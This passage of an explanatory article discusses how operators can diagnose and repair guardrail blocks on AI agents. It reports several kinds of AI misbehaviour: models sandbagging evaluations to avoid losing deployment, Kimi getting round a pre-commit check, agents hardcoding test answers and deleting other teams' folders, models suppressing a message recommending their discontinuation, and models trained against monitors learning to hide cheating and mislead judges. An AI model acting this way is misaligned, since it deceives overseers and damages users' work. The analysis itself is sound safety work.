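A researcher who had worked on an earlier, larger study of o3 objected that some combination of edits could probably stop even a model deliberately trained to sandbag from doing so. The earlier study had instead varied the consequences of a high score. o3 showed no statistically significant sandbagging when the consequences were harmless, but it did sandbag when a high score would prevent its deployment or make it lose its knowledge.

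Kroiz and Singh's side replied that only the consequences about deployment clashed with the sentence in the prompt, so only they could cause the confusion. Settling this required removing the sentence and then varying the consequences, and the critic had data from such a test, with 200 runs per version. Without the sentence, o3 still sandbagged significantly in many versions that threatened deployment or knowledge, and in none of those with harmless consequences. Kroiz and Singh's side accepted that this answered their objection and said they regretted how strongly they had worded their conclusion about o3.

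They did respond to the objection that anyone can find an edit that works. They said that none of the edits told the model not to sandbag, and that they had designed the edits for R1 and then tried them on o3 once, without searching for a version that gave the answer they wanted.

For R1, confusion is a good explanation, and both the reasoning and the edits support it. For o3, both sets of results can be correct. If a behaviour needs both a confusing prompt and a consequence that matters to the model, removing either one will stop it. The edits may also have weakened the consequences, because a threat is less prominent in a longer file, under a heading that tells models to ignore it. The critic claimed only that the consequences explain some of o3's sandbagging. The data support that claim, but neither side's results show how much they explain.

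So an operator shouldn't clear an agent just because a clarification stopped the behaviour. The operator should test the innocent explanation and the suspicious one with separate changes. If C deletes folders because it misreads R2, a clearer rule should reduce the deletions, and whether C expects a review should make no difference. If C also deletes more often when it has been led to expect no review, misreading doesn't fully explain the deletions.

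If an agent keeps misbehaving after a clarification, that doesn't prove the agent is at fault either. Before settling on their edits, Kroiz and Singh's team had tried telling R1 that the goal was to accurately measure its maximum mathematical ability. R1 still sandbagged in 35% of runs. In many of those runs, it repeated the new sentence and then gave more weight to the file. Someone who had tried only this edit would have concluded that R1 understood the request and defied it.

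### A blocked commit

One case in *Model Incrimination* closely resembles a guardrail alert. Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to a software library and then commit its work, which means saving it to the project's history. The check runs before every commit and blocks the commit if it finds a certain kind of coding error. The library already contained many such errors, so the new check blocked Kimi's own commit. Kimi could either fix all the old errors or go against its instructions by working around the check. It worked around the check in 13% of runs.

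Kimi often wrote in its reasoning that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, and sometimes that its own approach was more proper than the user's. The researchers treated the first remark as a hypothesis. If Kimi was avoiding work, it should work around the check less often when there were fewer errors to fix. It did, and the rate fell smoothly with the number of errors. A gradual decline is stronger evidence than a behaviour that vanishes after one edit, because an accidental side effect of editing is unlikely to change in step with the amount of work.

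When the researchers described the situation and asked what an agent ought to do, Kimi never said that the agent shouldn't touch the old errors. If that belief explained Kimi's behavior, it should sometimes have said so.

The researchers then looked for signs that Kimi knew the user would object, the criterion that separates misalignment from a mistake. They let it choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the workaround, and a broad one that would find it. If Kimi had something to hide, it should have chosen the narrow review more often after a workaround than after honest work, but it didn't. This is weaker evidence than the result on the number of errors, because Kimi may have suspected a test, failed to see that the narrow review would miss the workaround, or been willing to cut a corner but not to conceal it.

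In an operator's log, this would count as unwanted behaviour under a sound rule, but it wouldn't prove that the agent knowingly broke the rule. The finding also suggests that agents will use workarounds most often where honest compliance takes the most work, so an operator could look there first.

The explanation for one agent's behaviour may not apply to another agent in the same position. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes coding tasks with a test that contradicted the rest of the assignment. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 episodes, usually by adding a line that returned the expected answer for that one test, and never explained the conflict. The newer Kimi K3 cheated in 83 of 120 episodes, but in 70 of those it explained the conflict and asked the team to correct the test. The researchers also tried a "guardian" cue, named after the criminologists' term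 for someone whose presence discourages an offence. The cue strongly changed Kimi K3's behaviour but had no effect on Gemini's. If the company had tried the cue only on Gemini, it would have wrongly concluded that such cues don't affect agents.

### Changing twelve things at once

Changing one feature at a time can miss causes that matter only in combination. Kroiz and Singh's team had Kimi K2.5 improve a funding email for a company in Myanmar whose product, according to its internal files, served to monitor a population. Kimi warned the investors in 65% of runs, and moving the company to Sweden only lowered this to 59%. But stronger reasons to warn were hiding the country's effect. Once the researchers had removed the main ethical, legal and honesty concerns from the files, the same move cut warnings from 19% to 3%.

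A larger experiment can deal with this by varying many features together. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, varied 12 factors in 11 simulated workplaces and tested 23 models in 628,653 runs. In one workplace, an assistant decides which messages a chief executive should see, and one message recommends discontinuing the assistant. The researchers measured how often a model did something *unsanctioned*, such as suppressing that message.

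They called six of the factors strategic because these should matter to an agent pursuing a goal. These include a threat of replacement, human review of the agent's actions, and whether the unsanctioned action would achieve anything. The other six include the date, the amount of irrelevant text, and instructions to avoid actions that people would disapprove of. They set every factor randomly and independently in each run, so when runs with and without a threat are compared, the other 11 factors balance out on average.

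The analysis uses logistic regression, the same kind of model as the one for the company's table of blocks:

log-odds of an unsanctioned action = baseline for that model and workplace + effect of factor 1 + … + effect of factor 12

The results are odds ratios, so a ratio of 2 raises a 1% rate to about 2% and a 33% rate to 50%. This version has no interaction terms, so the researchers would have to add one to capture a combination like that in the funding email.

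Giving a model an explicit goal, or putting its goal in conflict with what the humans wanted, multiplied the odds of unsanctioned actions by roughly 1.5. When either factor clearly affected a particular model in a particular workplace, the effect was an increase 92% of the time. Instructions also had large effects, especially those that discouraged misbehaviour or encouraged the model to consult people. Whether the action would work made little difference. This is some evidence that the models weren't calculating consequences carefully, though the researchers note that this factor was often subtler in the text than the threats and conflicts.

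To compare the two groups of factors, they measured how much the regression's fit improved with the strategic factors alone (*a*), with the others alone (*b*) and with all 12 (*c*):

strategic share = (*a* − *b* + *c*) / 2*c*

If the two improvements add up to *c*, this share equals *a*/*c*. It averaged slightly over half and was between 30% and 70% for most models. A different list of factors could have produced a different split.

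UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* offers a rule for interpreting such results. If clarifying the instructions stops the behaviour, ambiguity is a reasonable explanation. If the behaviour becomes more common when the agent's goals conflict with the operator's, broader misalignment is more likely. One of the study's own cases shows how the second part can fail. An employee asked an assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and not sending it counted as unsanctioned behaviour. Recent Claude models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but often asked the user for clarification first when there was one. The conflict had a very large effect, but asking before sending a contentious email doesn't suggest misalignment.

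Järviniemi and colleagues also warn about *circular analysis*, in which researchers search for a scenario that produces a behaviour and then use the same scenario to explain it. Suppose a researcher writes 20 versions of a scenario in which a model faces replacement. The threat of replacement has no effect, and the model misbehaves 5% of the time in every version. If the researcher runs each version 20 times, there is about a four-in-five chance that the model misbehaves in three or more runs of at least one version, a rate of 15% or higher. The researcher picks that version, removes the threat, runs it again and gets about 5%. The threat appears to have caused the misbehaviour, but the first rate was high only because the researcher picked the version with the highest rate. Statisticians call this drop *regression to the mean*.

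The institute had this problem too. Its first scenarios typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so it revised them until some appeared. To limit the bias this could introduce, it tested each revision on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models, rather than on the combination most likely to produce such behaviour. This makes the comparisons between factors fairer but doesn't make the scenarios typical of ordinary work, and the researchers say it is unclear how well the results carry over.

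An operator investigating a real alert starts in a better position, because the scenario came from actual work. But the log is skewed toward trouble in the same way, and picking its most alarming entry adds to the skew. The operator can correct for this by rerunning the unchanged scenario alongside the edited one, the same number of times each.

### Fifty reruns of one deletion

The company chooses one of C's 13 unclear incidents. A user had asked C to free up disk space, and C tried to delete a folder of test data that belonged to another team. The company restores the files, restarts from the user's request, and counts every attempt to delete the folder.

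The clearer version of R2 tells C not to delete any file or folder that existed before the session or that another person or agent has made since, even if it looks temporary. The company also gives the job to agent A under the original wording of R2.

| Version | Runs with an attempted deletion |
|---|---|
| Agent C, original rule | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Agent C, clearer rule | 27 of 50 (54%) |
| Agent A, original rule | 4 of 50 (8%) |

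For two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each from *n* runs, the 95% interval for the difference is approximately:

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*]

The clearer rule lowered C's deletion rate by 6 percentage points, with an interval for the reduction from about −13 to +25. The new wording might therefore have prevented a good many deletions or made them slightly more common. About 190 runs of each version would narrow the interval to roughly 10 points either side. The company may not need that precision, because C still deletes the folder in about half of the runs under the clearer rule, which is far too often.

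The difference between C and A is 52 points, with an interval from about 36 to 68. Chance can't explain a gap that large, and neither can the rule, because both agents had the same one. If unclear wording had been the cause, C might, for example, have gone from 30 deletions to 5 under the clearer rule, and A might have deleted the folder in 28 runs under the original. The company would then have rewritten R2 and left C unchanged.

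Before blaming C, the company reads some of the 27 transcripts to check whether C overlooked the new wording or misread it, the way R1 misread its clarification. If C restates the rule correctly in most of them, the cause is probably something C has and A lacks, which could be the model, the program around it or its standing instructions. If both agents run on the same model and in the same program, the company can give A a copy of C's standing instructions. If A then deletes the folder as often as C does, the fault lies in those instructions, which the company wrote itself.

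To find out whether C overlooked the owner or noticed and went ahead anyway, the company has to change what C can see. Anthropic did this with two of its real incidents. When it added clues that Claude Opus 4.7 had no authorisation to attack its target, the model went ahead much less often, so its assumption that it had permission did influence its behaviour. With Mythos 5, Anthropic made it clearer that the surroundings were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but acted much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its stated belief that it was in a simulation therefore explains less of its behaviour than its reasoning suggested.

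The company adds one line to C's transcript just before the deletion, naming the folder's owner. In a control version, the added line is the same length but gives the folder's size, in case any interruption makes C more careful. Suppose C deletes the folder in 31 of 50 runs when the line gives the size and in 12 of 50 when it names the owner. The difference is 38 percentage points, with an interval from about 20 to 56.

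Most of C's deletions in this incident therefore seem to have happened because C didn't notice who owned the folder. The added line may also have hinted that ownership mattered, which would exaggerate the effect. Even so, C went ahead with the deletion in about a quarter of the runs that showed the owner's name. The company should read those 12 transcripts closely, since overlooking the owner is unlikely to explain them.

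More runs of this incident would narrow the intervals but reveal nothing about the other 12 unclear incidents, where C may have had different information and different reasons. The company would learn more by running each of those 12 incidents 20 times, ten with the owner's name and ten with the folder's size, for a total of 240 runs.

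## Choosing a repair and checking that it works

The company now has a verdict on most of its blocks, and each verdict calls for a different repair.

| Verdict | Repair | What tends not to work |
|---|---|---|
| Detector error | Retune the detector, or give it the fact it lacks | Rewriting a sound rule |
| Faulty rule | Amend the rule, usually with a narrow exception | Making the detector less sensitive, which also lets violations through |
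| Ambiguous policy | Rewrite the policy and name someone to decide doubtful cases | Settling each case without changing the text |
| Unwanted behaviour, by mistake | Give the agent the information it needed | Sterner instructions |
| Knowing violation | Take away the access the agent misused, then retrain or replace it | Clearer wording alone |

R1 needs an exception for test reports. R3 needs new wording. It also needs a named person to decide any cases the new wording doesn't settle and to record each decision for the next revision.

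R2 needs several repairs because agent C's 60 incidents had several causes. A list of the folders each session has created would help the guardrail avoid the 14 detector errors, and an exception for old builds would prevent the 16 blocks caused by the faulty rule. For the other 30, the company should show C who owns a folder before C deletes anything. In reruns of one incident, showing the owner's name cut C's deletion rate from 62% to 24%. That is still too high, so the company should also remove C's permission to delete folders it did not create. Most operators can't retrain a model they rent, but they can change its standing instructions, limit its tools, or switch to another model.

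Claude Code's configuration guide makes similar distinctions. If auto mode keeps blocking the same destination, Anthropic advises adding it to the list of places the organisation trusts, because the classifier probably lacks context. If the user wants a command to run without review from then on, they can add an allow rule. If they want to allow an action only once, they can say that they intend it and let Claude try again.

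### Containing the agent before the verdict

The company doesn't need to explain C's 13 unclear incidents before restricting C. Removing C's permission to delete other people's folders prevents the harm whether C overlooked the owner or ignored the rule. The restriction causes some delay, but the company can reverse it, whereas it may not be able to recover a colleague's only copy of some test results if C deletes it.

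OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on its models, also puts containment first. A flag means someone should review the agent's actions, but it doesn't prove that the agent disobeyed. The developer's program should stop carrying out actions from that conversation, avoid retrying automatically, and keep the records. The person responsible should then compare the agent's actions with the intended work and check any changes already made. OpenAI's monitor may flag an action only after it has finished, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo the action. For some types of request, the monitor sends an alert without stopping the agent.

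OpenAI followed this order with a model built for long tasks. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), it describes pausing internal access to the model after failures that its existing tests had missed, then building new tests and monitoring before restoring limited access.

Before restricting C, the company should save the transcripts and files it needs for reruns. It should also set a date to review the restriction, or it may never finish the diagnosis.

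### The price of lifting R1

Suppose each R1 block costs the company $10 in lost time, so 380 blocks cost $3,800 a month. A harmful upload, such as a customer database sent to a stranger, would cost $500,000. Lifting R1 pays only if it raises the monthly chance of such an upload by less than:

$3,800 / $500,000 = 0.76%

The company could instead make an exception for its own storage account at the test-report host. That would remove 290 of the blocks.

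| Change | Blocks removed | Monthly saving | The change pays if it adds less than this monthly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| From R1 to the exception | 290 | $2,900 | 0.58% |
| From R1 to no rule | 380 | $3,800 | 0.76% |
| From the exception to no rule | 90 | $900 | 0.18% |

Because the exception is available, the last row is the relevant one for deciding whether to lift R1. Readers sampled 40 uploads that R1 had blocked and judged that 6 should stay forbidden, which suggests about 57 unwanted uploads a month. The exception should keep blocking nearly all of these, while lifting R1 would let them all through. Lifting R1 would therefore be better than the exception only if fewer than about 1 in 32,000 unwanted uploads caused the $500,000 loss, or fewer than about 1 in 3,200 if the loss were only $50,000.

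The company's history can't show that the risk is that low. A year without a harmful upload is compatible with a monthly chance of one as high as 22%, and it would take about 33 years without one to bring that limit below 0.76%. R1 was also in force during those months, so they are weak evidence of what would happen without it.

The exception carries some risk too, because an agent might send customer data to the test-report account by mistake. The company controls that account and could delete the data, so the loss should be smaller. The exception should cover only test reports sent to that account. If it covered the whole host, agents could upload files to any stranger's account there.

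### Fixes that grant too much

After a wrongful block, system administrators have to decide how much access to allow. Xu, Naing and colleagues (2017) found in *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?* that they often allow too much. Many work by trial and error until the denial goes away. In 38.1% of the cases, which came from online forums and mailing lists, the fix opened a security hole. People probably ask for help with their harder problems, so the rate in everyday work may be lower.

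Xu and colleagues put much of the blame on denial messages that don't explain enough. Shen, Shan and Zhou, in *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*, tested this with 32 administrators and six real problems. With the original messages, the administrators made 27 fixes that granted too much access. They made one when the messages gave more detail, such as who was denied, the attempted action and its target.

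The same team also built a tool that lists several possible fixes and what else each one would permit. In *Multiview*, 20 people each solved five problems, some with the tool's report and some without. With the report, 2% of fixes were insecure, compared with 44% without it. In one problem, a student volunteer needed to see this year's applications, and some participants added the volunteer to the admissions officers' group, which could also open financial records. The team tested its own tools in both studies, and a single security expert judged the fixes in the second, but the differences are large.

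Users of coding agents also write approval rules that are too broad. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that automatically approves some shell commands. Many of these rules approve anything run through a programming language such as Python, which in practice permits almost any action. Claude Code's auto mode ignores such broad rules, but they apply again when the user leaves it.

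Adding a restriction can also accidentally remove protection. If an administrator adds a soft block to auto mode's list and leaves out the entry that keeps the defaults, the new list replaces every built-in soft block, including the one on force-pushes. After any change, someone should print the rules in force and read them.

### Replaying the log

The company can test a new rule on old actions before enforcing it. Multiview does this with access requests, replaying them under the old and new settings and listing those whose result changes. On one university department's website, checking every possible request would have taken about 5 billion replays. Ruling out requests that the proposed changes couldn't affect left about 18,000 replays, which took 29 seconds.

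Suppose the company replays the month's 1,000 attempted uploads under the amended R1. The old rule blocked 380 of them, and the new one should release only the 290 test reports. If it releases 297, someone reads the seven extra uploads.

An ordinary month may contain few serious violations, so the company adds known ones from the six unwanted uploads its readers found and the forbidden halves of its matched pairs. The new version should stop every one that the old version stopped. Comparing individual cases is important because an improved total can hide new failures. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode's classifier, Apollo Research retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but it also missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

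When a rule changes, the expected answers in its test set have to change too. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes how the coding company Cursor tested a classifier similar to auto mode's. Cursor reduced about 12 hours of its developers' sessions to 6,122 labelled examples, and had to relabel or rebuild the test set each time it changed the categories in its policy. For R1, the label on test reports has to change from "forbidden" to "allowed", or a correct new rule will seem to fail.

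Cursor also ran the same cases repeatedly. When the classifier gave mixed results, such as allowing a case six times and blocking it four times, the policy or the prompt was usually underspecified. The company can likewise run its new wording of R3 several times on each of the 16 disputed blocks before asking its readers to judge them again.

### Observation-only mode and expiry dates

After the replay, the company runs the new rule in *observation-only mode*, much like Anthropic's shadow deployment. The new rule records whether it would block each live action, while the old rule still does the blocking. This tests the new rule on situations that weren't in the old log. When the company switches to the new rule, it keeps the old one running in observation-only mode for a few months. The company lists every action that the new rule allows but the old one would have blocked, and someone reads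 a sample.

Each exception should also have an owner and an expiry date. Shen and colleagues point out that users tell administrators when the system denies them access, but rarely notice or complain when they have too much. An exception that is too broad therefore produces no alerts or complaints. If the R1 exception expires after 90 days, its owner has to show that the test script still needs it.

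### How agents respond to a changed rule

Replay assumes that the agents would have done the same things under the new rule. In the incident where Claude tried to publish an internal report on a public site, it did so only after an upload to an internal drive had failed. Suppose a company replays older logs to test a new rule that blocks uploads to that drive. The logs contain successful uploads and no attempts to use a public site, so the replay predicts some extra blocks and no leaks, even though a blocked agent might then try a public site.

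Loosening a rule also changes what agents do. C made 45 repeat attempts after its first deletions failed, most of which would not have happened if the guardrail had allowed the first attempts. An agent whose upload succeeds goes on to do work that isn't in the old log. Observation-only mode has the same limitation, because the agent never receives the new rule's verdicts.

The company can therefore enforce the new rule in a random share of sessions for a few weeks. It should compare unwanted actions in those sessions and the rest, including actions the guardrail didn't block, because a drop in blocks could mean agents have found a way around the rule. It can also restart old sessions on an isolated machine at the point where the old and new rules give different results. A trial of a few weeks is much too short to measure the risk of a rare disaster, so the company still needs backups and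 limits on what the agents can reach.

### Training an agent against its own monitor

A company that can retrain its agent might penalise it whenever the guardrail fires. If alerts then fall, the agent may have stopped misbehaving or it may have learned to avoid detection. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, uses a simple model to work out when each is likely. The agent earns a reward of 1 for appearing to complete a task, and loses it if a monitor catches it cheating. Its average payoffs are:

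open cheating = 1 − *d*ₒ − *k*

hidden cheating = 1 − *d*ₕ − *k* − *c*

Here *d*ₒ and *d*ₕ are the chances that the monitor catches open and hidden cheating, *k* is the deduction from the agent's reward for cheating, and *c* is the extra deduction for hiding it. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of hidden cheating, and both deductions are 0.05. Open cheating then earns a net reward of 0.05, and hidden cheating earns 0.60. On a task the agent can't solve honestly, giving up earns nothing, so training favours hidden cheating. When the agent switches from open to hidden cheating, alerts fall by two-thirds even if it cheats as often as before. The monitor would have to catch more than 90% of hidden cheating to make it earn less than giving up.

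The same penalty can bring back honest work on tasks the agent is confident it can solve. Nobody has measured these drawbacks in real training, and the nine experiments that Hochberg compares had mixed results. In one, a model lost reward when a second model caught it cheating. After long training it still cheated, but it no longer revealed its intent in its reasoning. In another, penalising blatant cheating prevented both the cheating and its spread to other kinds of misbehaviour.

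In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model on coding problems that it could cheat on by overwriting the tests. Most runs ended in cheating despite penalties. The model learned to surround its cheating with reassuring explanations that misled the language model judging it. A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work. Simulated monitors that made random errors worked as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, probably because random errors leave no pattern to exploit. Better designs helped, and in a medical chat task they reduced the unwanted behaviour to the level of a model trained without the loophole.

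Training can also make transcripts less useful as evidence. OpenAI accidentally graded some models' reasoning during training. It found no clear sign that the reasoning had become harder to monitor, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* argues that OpenAI's evidence is also compatible with serious damage.

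Hochberg recommends removing whatever rewards the cheating, for example by fixing a test that the agent can overwrite, and rewarding agents for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. The developer should also keep a second monitor out of training. If only the training monitor's alerts fall, the agent has probably learned to hide the behaviour. If both monitors' alerts fall, the agent may have stopped cheating, or it may have learned to hide it in ways that also fool the second monitor. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, judges that were not used in training also became much worse at recognising the model's cheating.

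An operator who never trains a model can still create this problem. If the company tries ten versions of C's instructions and keeps the one with the fewest alerts, it may have picked the version whose commands the guardrail is worst at recognising. It should instead compare the versions by reading random samples of their actions, including ones the guardrail didn't block.

### Asking a person to approve each action

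Anthropic's 2026 study suggests that people would miss most of the dangerous commands if the company had them approve the agents' commands instead of repairing the guardrail. In the study, 1,053 professional testers worked in a specially built environment, where each met one planted command. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Approving the planted command did not cause anything dangerous to run.

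| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have stopped only six more commands. The testers also became less careful as the prompts added up, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

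The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer whose files are at risk. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous. Ji and colleagues found that auto mode did no better than chance on borderline commands, so the study doesn't show that a classifier is better than a person at deciding borderline cases. Anthropic also sells the product that did well.

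Anthropic compared sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who approve commands by hand may do riskier work.

People do pay attention to some requests. Claude Code users approve nearly every individual command, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude submits. Plans come up less often than commands and give the user more to judge.

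Cursor tries to keep interruptions rare. Its classifier reviews only actions that fixed rules and the sandbox haven't handled, and it blocks about 4% of those. When it blocks an action, it tells the agent why, and the agent can often find a safer way to continue without asking the user. About 7% of chats include at least one interruption. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. The 4% covers only reviewed actions, so the two figures may not be comparable, and neither measures how many harmful actions got through.

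Some companies use a classifier for routine work and have people handle particular kinds of action. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three of Anthropic's customers. Engineers at the self-driving company Nuro forbid the most dangerous commands outright. At Gusto, one engineer checks every call by hand when working on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode so that it doesn't approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these examples, and they include no measurements of harm.

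The invented company could do the same with C's deletions. Once it has fixed the detector errors and exempted old builds, about 30 requests a month should remain. A person can read that many carefully, especially if each request names the folder's owner and lists what C would delete.
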